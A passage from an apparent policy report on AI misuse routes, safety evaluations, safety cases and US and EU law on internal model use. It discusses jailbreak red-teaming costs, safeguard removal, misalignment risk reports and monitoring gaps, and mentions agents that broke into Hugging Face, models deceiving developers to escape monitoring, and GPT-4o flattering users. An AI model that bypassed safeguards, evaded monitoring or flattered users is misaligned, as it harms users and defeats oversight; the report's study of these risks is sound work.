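Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, provides a rare measurement of the effect. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company noticed that the model kept improving at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in two stages of training, removed that material from both, and kept the general coding tasks.

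Moonshot then tested two versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each version had three attempts per task to write a working exploit. The version without the data cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the version for release solved 81%.

The filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which is a large effect, but it looks smaller beside the improvement from the rest of the training. The original K3 had scored 33.3% on the same test, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Without the filtering, the score would have risen by about 57 percentage points, so the filtering prevented only about a sixth of that rise.

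A few more attempts might also make up the difference. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, an 81% success rate within three attempts would mean about 43% per attempt, and five attempts would bring the filtered model to about 94%. The remaining tasks are probably harder, so the real gain would be smaller. But someone who runs the model privately can make as many attempts as their hardware allows.

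The modest result isn't surprising. Moonshot started from a pre-trained model, so the filter couldn't remove what K3 had already learned. Hacking also draws on general coding skills, which Moonshot kept in the training.

Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what open-weight models could do in cybersecurity, not to remove the ability altogether. It reported that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored higher, at 85.7%. As Maier points out, outsiders can't check these comparisons because the test is Moonshot's own. NIST, the US standards agency, published a score of 32% for K3 on ExploitBench, but its closeness to Moonshot's 33.3% doesn't confirm Moonshot's figure, because the two tests use different tasks.

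Filtering has worked better in biology. Casper and colleagues report that several teams greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons by filtering the pre-training data. Removing material on a whole scientific field seems to produce more durable safeguards than removing a narrow topic or examples of a bad attitude, such as toxic language. However, filtering was ineffective in a test on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The results may conflict because the teams filtered differently, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed, so the cause is hard to identify.

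Suppose a developer has a billion documents, of which one in 10,000, or 100,000 in total, is hazardous. A filter that catches 99% of the hazardous documents leaves 1,000 behind. If it also wrongly removes 1% of the harmless documents, it discards about ten million of them, or roughly a hundred for every hazardous one it removes. A stricter filter would leave fewer hazardous documents but discard more useful material.

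Nobody knows how many hazardous documents can safely remain in the training data after filtering. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. Models can also infer facts that no single document states, so a model might gain a dangerous ability from documents that a filter correctly passed as harmless. A developer may discover a filtering mistake only at the end of a long training run, when correcting it could mean training the model again.

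Casper and colleagues describe a method that needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, so computing power isn't the main obstacle. However, the method also discarded many harmless documents.

Hossain and colleagues tested defences that rely on refusal and left filtered models out, so the failures they found are no evidence against filtering.

### What retraining or outside documents could restore

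A few dozen examples can be enough to train a model not to refuse, but undoing the filtering of its training data requires teaching it the missing knowledge. Someone would have to find the relevant material, judge whether it is accurate and train the model on enough of it. Casper and colleagues report that filtered models resist picking up harmful behaviour from just a few examples.

This extra work is a bigger obstacle for a novice than for a trained virologist, who could probably assemble good material but might not need the model's help. The novice would benefit more from the model but is less able to tell a sound paper from a bad one. Filtering is therefore most useful against novices, but only until one capable person publishes a retrained copy that everyone else can download instead of doing the work themselves.

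A user can sometimes get around filtering without retraining the model. Because a filtered model can still read and reason, the user can put a document into the prompt, or connect the model to a search tool, and ask it to explain what it finds. The model may lack the background to notice what a document leaves out, so a few pages are a poor substitute for broad knowledge of a field, but they may be enough if the user is missing only one fact.

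Filtering should therefore protect best when the missing material is scarce and takes years of study to understand. It should protect less in cybersecurity, where defenders publish large amounts of technical detail so that others can repair their systems. The security data that Moonshot removed is probably easy to replace, and a skilled team could plausibly train some of the lost ability back into K3.1 Pro.

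### No monitoring and no recall

A person can run an open-weight model offline, where its developer can't see the requests. No one can notice that the same user has spent three weeks working towards an attack, or warn the victim. Researchers also have little evidence about how people use these models, which makes it hard to weigh the benefits against the harm.

A developer also cannot withdraw a flawed open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say people download more than three million times a month. The company could publish a corrected version, but users would decide whether to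 switch, and those who preferred the old behaviour would have a reason not to.

Many users keep the safeguards. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on an open-weight model doesn't want it to discuss explosives, so the bank will probably leave the refusals in place and add a filter. These safeguards limit misuse by the bank's customers, as they would on a hosted model, but they don't restrain the bank.

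Responsibility becomes harder to assign as copies multiply. One person may remove a model's refusals, another may train the result on new material, and a third may compress it and publish it from another country. Any of them could introduce a harmful behaviour that the next person doesn't notice. If the final copy helps someone commit a crime, investigators may struggle to determine who made which change.

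Better agent software and newly published documents can also make a downloaded model more dangerous after its release. The developer has to anticipate these improvements before publishing the weights, which is one reason people disagree about whether developers should release some models' weights at all.

Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages. A developer would first offer the model through its own service, watch how people use it, and publish the weights only if no serious problem appeared. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in roughly this way, although the announcement didn't present the delay as a safety trial. Moonshot made the model available in its apps and API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, which left it at most 12 days to watch how people used the model and still decide to withhold the weights.

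## What a safety evaluation has to cover

Twelve days of watching Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps could show Moonshot how customers used the hosted model, but not what people would do with the weights. Any developer that tests only its public interface has a similar problem. To get from a safe interface to a safe model, it needs an argument with four premises:

1. Tests through the public interface found little harmful help.
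2. The testers tried as hard as real misusers would.
3. Everyone who matters meets the same safeguards.
4. The setup will not change.

Developers usually have good evidence for the test result and much less for the other premises.

Users with special permission face different safeguards from everyone else by design. GPT-6 Astra's public score on exploit tasks, for instance, was a poor guide to what a Daybreak Blue member could do with it. Safeguards can also differ for use inside the developer, sometimes without the developer's knowledge, as when 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models without biology filters. Internal use also limits what the test result can mean, because internal models have permissions that customers don't get in a chat window.

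Agent software makes the premise about effort false if the testers used a worse scaffold than an attacker would. It also makes the premise that the setup will not change false, because people keep publishing better scaffolds after a release. Modified open-weight copies make every premise false except the test result. Each copy can have different safeguards, its owner can keep changing it, and a team that retrains the weights has tried harder than anyone who only wrote prompts.

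More testing of the public interface can fix only the premise about effort. To fix the others, a developer has to test other configurations and retest them later.

### Trying as hard as a real misuser

Real attackers continue past the point where most tests stop. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red-team exercises end once harmful text appears, so nobody learns whether a person could act on it. They recommend comparing people who have ordinary tools such as a search engine, the model alone, and people working with the model. Their main measure is the uplift ratio:

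*U* = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

If 2% of participants complete a task with a search engine and 10% complete it with the model, *U* is 5. Vaccaro and colleagues give 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. They would use harmless stand-in tasks, because asking volunteers to build a weapon would be unethical, and then check how well the results predict performance on other tasks.

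An evaluation should report the raw figures alongside the ratio, because a rise from 0.02% to 0.1% also gives a *U* of 5. When nobody succeeds without the model, *U* becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made a new ability possible, but in a small study the absence of unaided successes could also be luck. If 5% of people could do the task unaided, a group of 20 would have a 36% chance of no successes.

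They also want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect that matters, since missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They would also vary the scaffold, the computing power, any further training and the participants' practice with the model, because a study that gives novices one afternoon in a chat window only shows what novices can do with that much time and access.

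### Testing with and without safeguards

A pre-mitigation evaluation tests a model without its safeguards, and a post-mitigation evaluation tests it with them in place. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should report both, because the right decision depends on the combination:

| Result without safeguards | Result with safeguards | What the developer could do |
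|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Offer the model through an API or publish the weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | Possibly release it, but improve the safeguards before the next model |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | Offer restricted API access and protect the weights from theft |
| Dangerous ability | Often complies | Hold the model back until the safeguards are stronger |

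A dangerous model tested with its safeguards on can look as harmless as a weak one, as the largest Llama-3 model did, but publishing its weights would still be reckless. A developer that tests only without safeguards may learn that a model is dangerous, but not whether it can safely offer the model to customers with them on.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) illustrated the point with four models that are now old. On questions about hazardous chemistry, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. When the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% of them, and each of the other three with fewer than 15%. Judged by compliance alone, o1 would look similar to Gemini, even though it knew about as much as GPT-4o. Both results are needed to see that o1 knew a lot and usually withheld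 it, so its safety depended on OpenAI keeping the weights secure.

The researchers chose their thresholds for concern (60% accuracy and 20% compliance) purely as an illustration. They also had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions mild enough to avoid refusals.

A pre-mitigation test needs a model that attempts everything it can do. Some developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so they never have a version from before it learned to refuse and may have to build one. Early tests sometimes fell short of this. Bowen and colleagues found that when Meta tested Llama 3.1 "without guardrails" for cybersecurity, the models still refused some requests, so the results may have understated what the models could do.

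Bowen and colleagues reviewed company practice in early 2025 and found that few developers reported both kinds of result. OpenAI had done so for o1. Anthropic reported on "low-refusal" versions of its models without defining the term, and Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards. The large developers' reports from 2026 are more informative, and some compare several configurations of one model.

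An evaluation has to test several configurations because developers can remove some safeguards and keep others. Under Daybreak Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its filters but kept its trained refusals, so neither a test of the public product nor a test of a helpful-only model would have shown what members could get from it. Those two tests cover the most and least restricted versions, and many people with special access use a version in between.

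Pre-mitigation and post-mitigation tests can both underestimate the danger a model poses. A better scaffold may reveal an ability that the pre-mitigation testers failed to draw out, and attackers may find a jailbreak that the post-mitigation testers missed.

### If few people have such access

A developer might object that testing a model without its safeguards exaggerates the risk, since hardly anyone can use it that way. Some evidence supports this. All but one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's threat intelligence report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, involved the company's weaker public models.

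This is a reason to test the public product thoroughly, but it is weak evidence that the other routes are safe. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 existed for only part of those months, and few people had access to any Mythos model. The report also covers only the misuse that Anthropic detected, and misuse is hardest to detect where there is no monitoring.

The objection also depends on the number of people with access staying fixed. Bowen and colleagues list several ways outsiders can obtain something close to an unsafeguarded model: jailbreaks, stolen weights, help from an insider, and fine-tuning services, which let customers train a hosted model further on their own data. In early 2025, Google's cloud platform let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 with no restrictions on the data they used, which made the model's safeguards trivial to remove.

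A pre-mitigation test estimates what someone could do after getting access. The number of people who will get access belongs in a separate estimate. A developer that has both can multiply them and may find that the risk is small. Without the test, it can't estimate the risk if 50,000 people get access instead of the 50 it expected.

The objection is right about how to present the results. Publishing a helpful-only model's score alone, as if any customer could get the same help, would mislead readers as badly as a score for the public version that ignores people with other kinds of access.

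### Too weak to cause harm, or prevented from causing it

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to cause a given harm, or because safeguards prevent the harm. If the model can't plan a serious attack even with the best scaffold, it can't plan one for an employee, an approved user or a thief, so an argument from weakness covers every route around the safeguards. An argument from safeguards applies only to people whose use of the model is subject to them.

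Anthropic used both kinds of argument about misalignment in its August 2026 Risk Report. It claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skill to do harm unnoticed, and that safeguards were likely to prevent catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it knew about. For unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, it claimed only that prevention was "somewhat likely". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong forum post, explains that the report breaks the risk into probabilities to multiply together. The post calls the claim about limited capabilities the most important one.

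An example with invented numbers shows why that claim matters so much. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned, a 5% chance of being skilled enough to act on it unnoticed, and a 30% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.075%. If a more capable successor has a 90% chance of being skilled enough, the risk rises to 1.35%, or 18 times as much, even with the same safeguards. A more skilled model would probably also defeat safeguards more often. If that chance doubled to 60%, the risk would be 36 times the original.

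METR evaluators reviewed Anthropic's claims about misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

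Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and they kept all their conclusions. They ran no new tests of the models for the review, so it is best read as an expert check of Anthropic's reasoning. Their agreement that the risk was low applies to the models as of July and gives little reassurance about stronger ones.

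An argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous also needs a test that the model fails, and such tests are becoming scarce. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on general trends and on information from Anthropic.

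By November the judgement was closer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The METR work covers AI research, not biology or hacking, where the argument that a model is too weak to cause catastrophe may hold for longer or may already have failed.

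### An example safety case

Once a developer knows that its model would be dangerous without safeguards, it has to argue that the safeguards are good enough. Clymer and colleagues wrote an example of such a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. It concerns a hypothetical chat assistant, and its conclusion is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. Three claims support the conclusion:

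- The assistant could exceed the threshold only by helping novices along one known path to harm.
- If the developer keeps the safeguards in place and follows its procedures, that help stays below the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A misuse attempt is a project that takes the novice more than two weeks.

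Most of the evidence concerns how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to harm, and red-teamers try to get useful answers past the safeguards. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unsafeguarded model's. It then plots how many requests each red-teamer fulfilled against the time they spent.

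Account bans would keep interrupting the red-teamers, so the developer doesn't enforce them during the main test. Instead, it tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team tries to get around the identity checks to work out how long the penalty should be.

The developer combines the curves into *E*(*r*), the time an attacker needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards. It then estimates the yearly risk:

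*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The integral is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. The developer estimates *R* with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

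In this model, safeguards work by wasting an attacker's time. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day, the relation between the two success curves is

*p*<sub>with safeguards</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>without safeguards</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose a project needs 100 requests and an attacker makes five a day. Without safeguards, the project takes 20 days, and an attacker who finishes has a 10% chance of success. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the same 10% chance takes 60 days to reach. Of 100 people who try, perhaps 50 would persist for 20 days but only 10 for 60, so the safeguards would reduce the expected number of successes from five to one.

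Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives figures for how long bypassing safeguards can take. In a public challenge, red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the filters on the first question, four got answers to all eight. They needed about 50 hours on average, and none took less than about 33. Even after they had seven answers, the last question took at least three more hours.

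The jailbreak answers were also less detailed than those from a helpful-only model. Averaged over the eight questions, passing jailbreak answers earned 4.8 points and helpful-only answers earned 7.0, although the jailbreak answers scored slightly higher on one question. The gap is partly because people moved on as soon as they passed. The results come from earlier filters, and Anthropic warned that the smaller ones it ran in production might be less robust.

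Finding a jailbreak takes fifty hours, but someone can buy one instead. Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for one, which is within the budget that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice. Their hypothetical developer therefore watches black markets and buys any jailbreak that a novice could afford.

The developer also keeps testing after release and promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a year-round stream of attempts, followed by a universal jailbreak that defeated the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow for harms that someone could cause in days.

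### People the safety case leaves out

For an approved user whose account has no filters, *E*(*r*) is close to zero, and in the example with 100 attempts, the expected number of successes returns to five. The user may also be a trained professional with a company's budget who needs only a few answers. The red team's hours measure the obstacles facing a novice who needs many answers.

Anthropic treats abuse of trusted users' exemptions as a separate threat and considers it unlikely given its safeguards. It pays outside firms to look for leaked API keys, especially those belonging to exempt organisations. This is a sensible precaution, but the 50 hours of red-team effort do not measure how hard it is to buy a leaked key.

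The example case covers only an assistant that people reach through an API, so it leaves out staff. An internal model can also cause harm without a malicious user. The case rests partly on evidence that the assistant can't cause large-scale harm on its own. That was a reasonable assumption for a chat assistant in 2025, but a developer would have to justify it again before giving agents access to its training clusters.

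The claim that the safeguards will stay in place does not hold if the weights are stolen. Clymer and colleagues support this claim by assuming that nobody outside the developer is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. The most capable state attackers probably have both. The assumption also covers only outsiders, whereas in the contractor incident Anthropic's own software flag had turned off the filters.

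Clymer and colleagues chose a narrow setting to work through one complete argument, and a developer could write further cases for its staff, its approved users and its weights. Developers are far from doing this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. She is writing about loss of control over AI, and adds that training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment tests.

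### A calculation with invented numbers

A developer can compare the routes by calculating the expected number of successful harmful uses a year through each one. This is the product of five quantities: the number of users, the share who intend harm, the number of attempts each of them makes a year, the chance that the model complies, and the chance that its help works. All the numbers below are invented.

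| Route | Users | Share with harmful intent | Attempts each | Model complies | Help works | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.10 |
| Special permission | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 90% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Use inside the developer | 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 95% | 10% | 0.095 |
| Agent software | 2,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.1% | 20% | 0.08 |
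| Modified open-weight copies | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 90% | 2% | 0.36 |

The public interface has 100 million users, 100 of whom intend harm. They make 2,000 attempts, and the model complies with two. One in 20 such answers leads to harm, so the expected number of harmful outcomes is 0.10.

The special-permission route has 10,000 times fewer users than the public interface but a higher total risk. The model complies 900 times as often, its help is twice as likely to work, and the share of users with harmful intent is ten times as high, assuming that some attackers will seek out or steal these accounts. Together, these differences make the risk per user 18,000 times as high, which outweighs the smaller number of users. The modified copies have the highest total risk because almost nothing stops people from trying, even though the help they give seldom works. A developer that tested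 only the public interface would examine about an eighth of the total risk.

The order depends heavily on the rate of harmful intent, about which developers have little evidence. If vetting lowered the rate among approved users to one in a million, the same as the public's, their total would be 0.018, less than a fifth of the total for the public interface. The calculation is more useful for finding which guess matters most than for producing a single answer.

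Multiplying averages also gives the wrong result when the quantities are correlated. Suppose that 99 of the 100 malicious public users never get the model to comply, and could make only about 4.5% of its answers work if it did. The other is an expert who gets it to comply with 10% of requests and can make half of the answers work. The average compliance rate is still 0.1% and the average chance that an answer works is still 5%. But because the same person is better at both getting answers and using them, the expert's 20 attempts produce two answers and one success, which is ten times the figure in the table.

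Attempts by different people can also be correlated. A compliance rate of 0.1% could mean that the model complies with two of the 2,000 requests every year. It could also mean that the model refuses every request for 499 years and then, in one year, complies with half of them because of a widely shared jailbreak. Both give an average of 0.10 successes a year, but the bad year would have 50. Clymer and colleagues also treat attempts as independent in their basic model, which is why their separate simulation of a sudden universal jailbreak matters.

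People can combine routes too. If approved users connect their accounts to agent software, the model still complies 90% of the time, but each malicious user now makes 200 attempts and the help works 20% of the time. The special-permission total rises from 0.18 to 3.6, more than four times the total for the whole table. A safeguard that lowers one row can also raise another, because someone whom a stricter filter turns away from the public interface may download a modified copy instead.

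The sum treats all successes as equally harmful, so a developer would need to calculate it separately for each kind of harm and multiply by the expected damage. It also leaves out harm by the model itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no malicious users, so a calculation that starts with malicious users would have put their risk at zero.

### Choosing what to test and when to repeat it

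A developer should start from the configurations that are actually running. Its records may be incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company overlooked the tests in which its fourth incident occurred until staff were preparing files for METR.

Three permission levels, four scaffolds and two versions of the weights already give 24 combinations. The calculation above can help a developer decide which ones to test fully, provided the calculation includes approved users with good agent software, the combination that produced the highest figure.

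Repeating every human study for every model update would take too long. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using earlier studies to predict uplift from scores on cheaper benchmarks, and running a new study when the predicted uplift crosses a set limit. These predictions work only while new models resemble the old ones, so some spot checks are still necessary. They also don't account for changes in who has access, because a benchmark score stays the same when a programme grows from 50 members to 5,000.

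Some events should therefore prompt a new test even when the model hasn't changed. For open-weight models, most of the testing has to happen before release, since nobody can recall the weights.

| Route | Configuration to test | Actor to assume | Event that should trigger a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product with all its usual safeguards | A patient novice who can buy a jailbreak | A new universal jailbreak, or a change to the filters or refusals |
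| Special permission | Each tier as its members get it, with good agent software | A skilled professional, or someone using that person's account | A new tier, looser rules or a large rise in membership |
| Use inside the developer | Internal and helpful-only versions with their real tools and permissions | A malicious employee, an intruder or the model itself | A stronger internal model, wider permissions or a gap in monitoring |
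| Agent software | The hosted model in the best available scaffolds, with long runs | A programmer who can leave out any protective step | A new scaffold or tool that clearly raises scores |
| Modified open-weight copies | The weights after removal of refusals and after retraining on missing material | A capable team that publishes its copy for novices to use | Before release, any change to the weights; afterwards, a cheaper way to modify them or a better scaffold |
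| Stolen weights | A helpful-only version with no filters or monitoring | A state or criminal group with its own computers | A security breach, or a move to a new computing provider |

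## Laws, company policies and release decisions

A developer can run every test in that table and keep the results to itself unless something obliges it to act on them or tell someone. That could be a law, a contract, a lawsuit or the developer's own published policy. How well these work depends on the route:

| Route | Who can control it | Who can see it | Who would answer for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
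| Special permission | The developer, account by account | The developer, if it keeps records | The user first, and the developer if it broke its own rules |
| Use inside the developer | The developer | The developer, state officials in summary, and any assessors it lets in | The developer |
| Agent software | The developer for the model, the software's author for the rest | The developer sees the requests, the user sees the actions | The user first, and less clearly the other two |
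| Modified open-weight copies | Whoever holds the copy | Often only that person | The person who misuses it, if anyone can find them |

Internal use should be the easiest route to regulate, since one company controls it and would be responsible for it. But outsiders know little about it, and many duties begin only when a model is released outside the company.

### What counts as deploying a model

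California's SB 53 was the first US state law on the safety of the most advanced models. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the governor signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

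When such a developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

This definition fits a product launch but applies less consistently to the other routes. Project Glasswing's partners were third parties who used Mythos Preview for their own work, so giving them access looks like deployment. The 50,000 feedback workers who had access to Anthropic's models without biology filters were helping to develop them, so this probably wasn't deployment. A model that only staff use, such as Model 2, never triggers the report.

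The report may leave out exemptions for approved users. It has to list the "generally applicable" restrictions on a model's use, and an exemption for selected accounts is not generally applicable. A developer must publish a new report for a substantially modified version of a model. This probably covers models with retrained weights, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. Turning off a filter for some customers leaves the model unchanged, so it probably doesn't require a new report.

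If an outsider publishes a scaffold that doubles a model's success rate at hacking, the developer hasn't deployed anything new. SB 53 leaves each developer to describe what would make it update its safety framework, so whether the scaffold prompts a fresh assessment depends on what the developer wrote.

### Internal use in California and New York

SB 53 has separate rules for internal use. A large developer must describe in its published framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders.

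The developer also has to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. By default they are due every three months, which is slow compared with the pace of releases. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If summaries are due every 91 days, a 42-day period starting at a random time would include a due date only about 46% of the time.

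New York's RAISE Act is close to a copy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 to align it with California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 it binds nobody. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is stricter in several places:

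| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can change the three-month schedule | The developer, if its schedule is reasonable | The developer, if the office agrees |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred |
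| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

New York's office can also write further rules, so its requirements may grow without a new vote.

Both states define "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The contractors who used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work did nothing that would qualify.

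The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. Nobody has reported any deaths or injuries, but both laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An evaluation designed to draw out such deception is exempt. OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not deception, so that exemption probably wouldn't apply. Lawyers could still dispute whether the agents' conduct raised the risk of a catastrophe.

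The reporting deadlines also start only when the developer notices the incident. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after it began, and a shorter deadline would not have reduced that delay. From 20 July, California's rule would have given OpenAI until 4 August to report the incident, and New York's until 23 July. OpenAI announced it on 21 July, before both deadlines.

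SB 53 also gives outsiders a source of information by protecting some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees for reporting a substantial danger to the attorney general, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another role who notices unmonitored agents has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Staff at a data-labelling vendor are not covered by SB 53's protection either, because they are not the developer's employees.

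A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Bad publicity may deter companies more, but it works poorly for duties they carry out in confidence.

### Whether the EU Act reaches a model that is never sold

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but unlike California's law it has no explicit rule for internal use. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) says it is an open question whether the Act applies to internal models, but argues that it mostly does.

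Suppose a US company has a coding model that only its staff use, some of them in Dublin. Apollo offers four ways the Act could apply. The company may have put an AI system into service for its own use in the EU. It may have placed the system on the EU market by using it in its business there. The Dublin staff may count as "deployers" located in the EU. And if only the California office runs the model but sends the code it generates to Dublin, the system's output is used in the EU.

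The main objection is that these arguments concern AI systems, while the Act's rules on the most dangerous general-purpose AI concern models. For models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market, and a coding model used in-house never seems to be placed there. Apollo replies by citing Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A useful internal model nearly always works inside such a system.

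The same recital also partly supports the other side, because it exempts a developer's own model used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The largest internal models are the ones likely to pose systemic risk, so on balance the recital favours Apollo. However, a recital only guides how courts read the binding articles, and those still refer to the market.

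Two exceptions in the Act could also matter. The first covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The second covers systems and models that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo reads the second exception narrowly because the Act distinguishes scientific research from work aimed at products. On that reading, the exception would cover a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks but not one that writes code for the next commercial model.

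Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following its voluntary code of practice, which several have signed. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, the code requires plans and risk reports for internal use, much like the two state laws. These requirements apply to a model that a signatory also sells. If a signatory never sells a model, it can still argue that the Act, and therefore the code, does not cover that model.

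### What developers could disclose

None of these regimes lists in detail what an internal-use report should contain. In their 2026 proposal, Charnock and colleagues suggest covering the model's capabilities, how the company uses it, the safety measures around it, and who governs it. They intend the list for both public documents, such as system cards, and private reports to regulators.

The categories are much more useful together. Suppose two developers report the same score on a hacking test, but one lets 40 researchers question the model on an isolated server, while the other lets 5,000 staff start agents that can run code on its training clusters. The second developer has far more to explain. A description of its monitoring would help only if readers also knew who could switch the monitoring off.

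The proposal weighs the risks of disclosure for each category. A list of unmonitored clusters would help an intruder, and disclosing a strong result on AI research could push a competitor to hurry. Sending the sensitive parts only to regulators reduces both risks, but the public then has to trust that the regulators have staff who can understand them.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a single report that would meet requirements in California, New York and the EU. The developer would write it whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that this use was safe. This trigger is better than a fixed date. It would have required a report on Mythos Preview in February, when staff first got access. Its weakness is that the developer decides what counts as "substantially" more capable, which is harder to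 judge when tests no longer register improvements.

### What companies have promised

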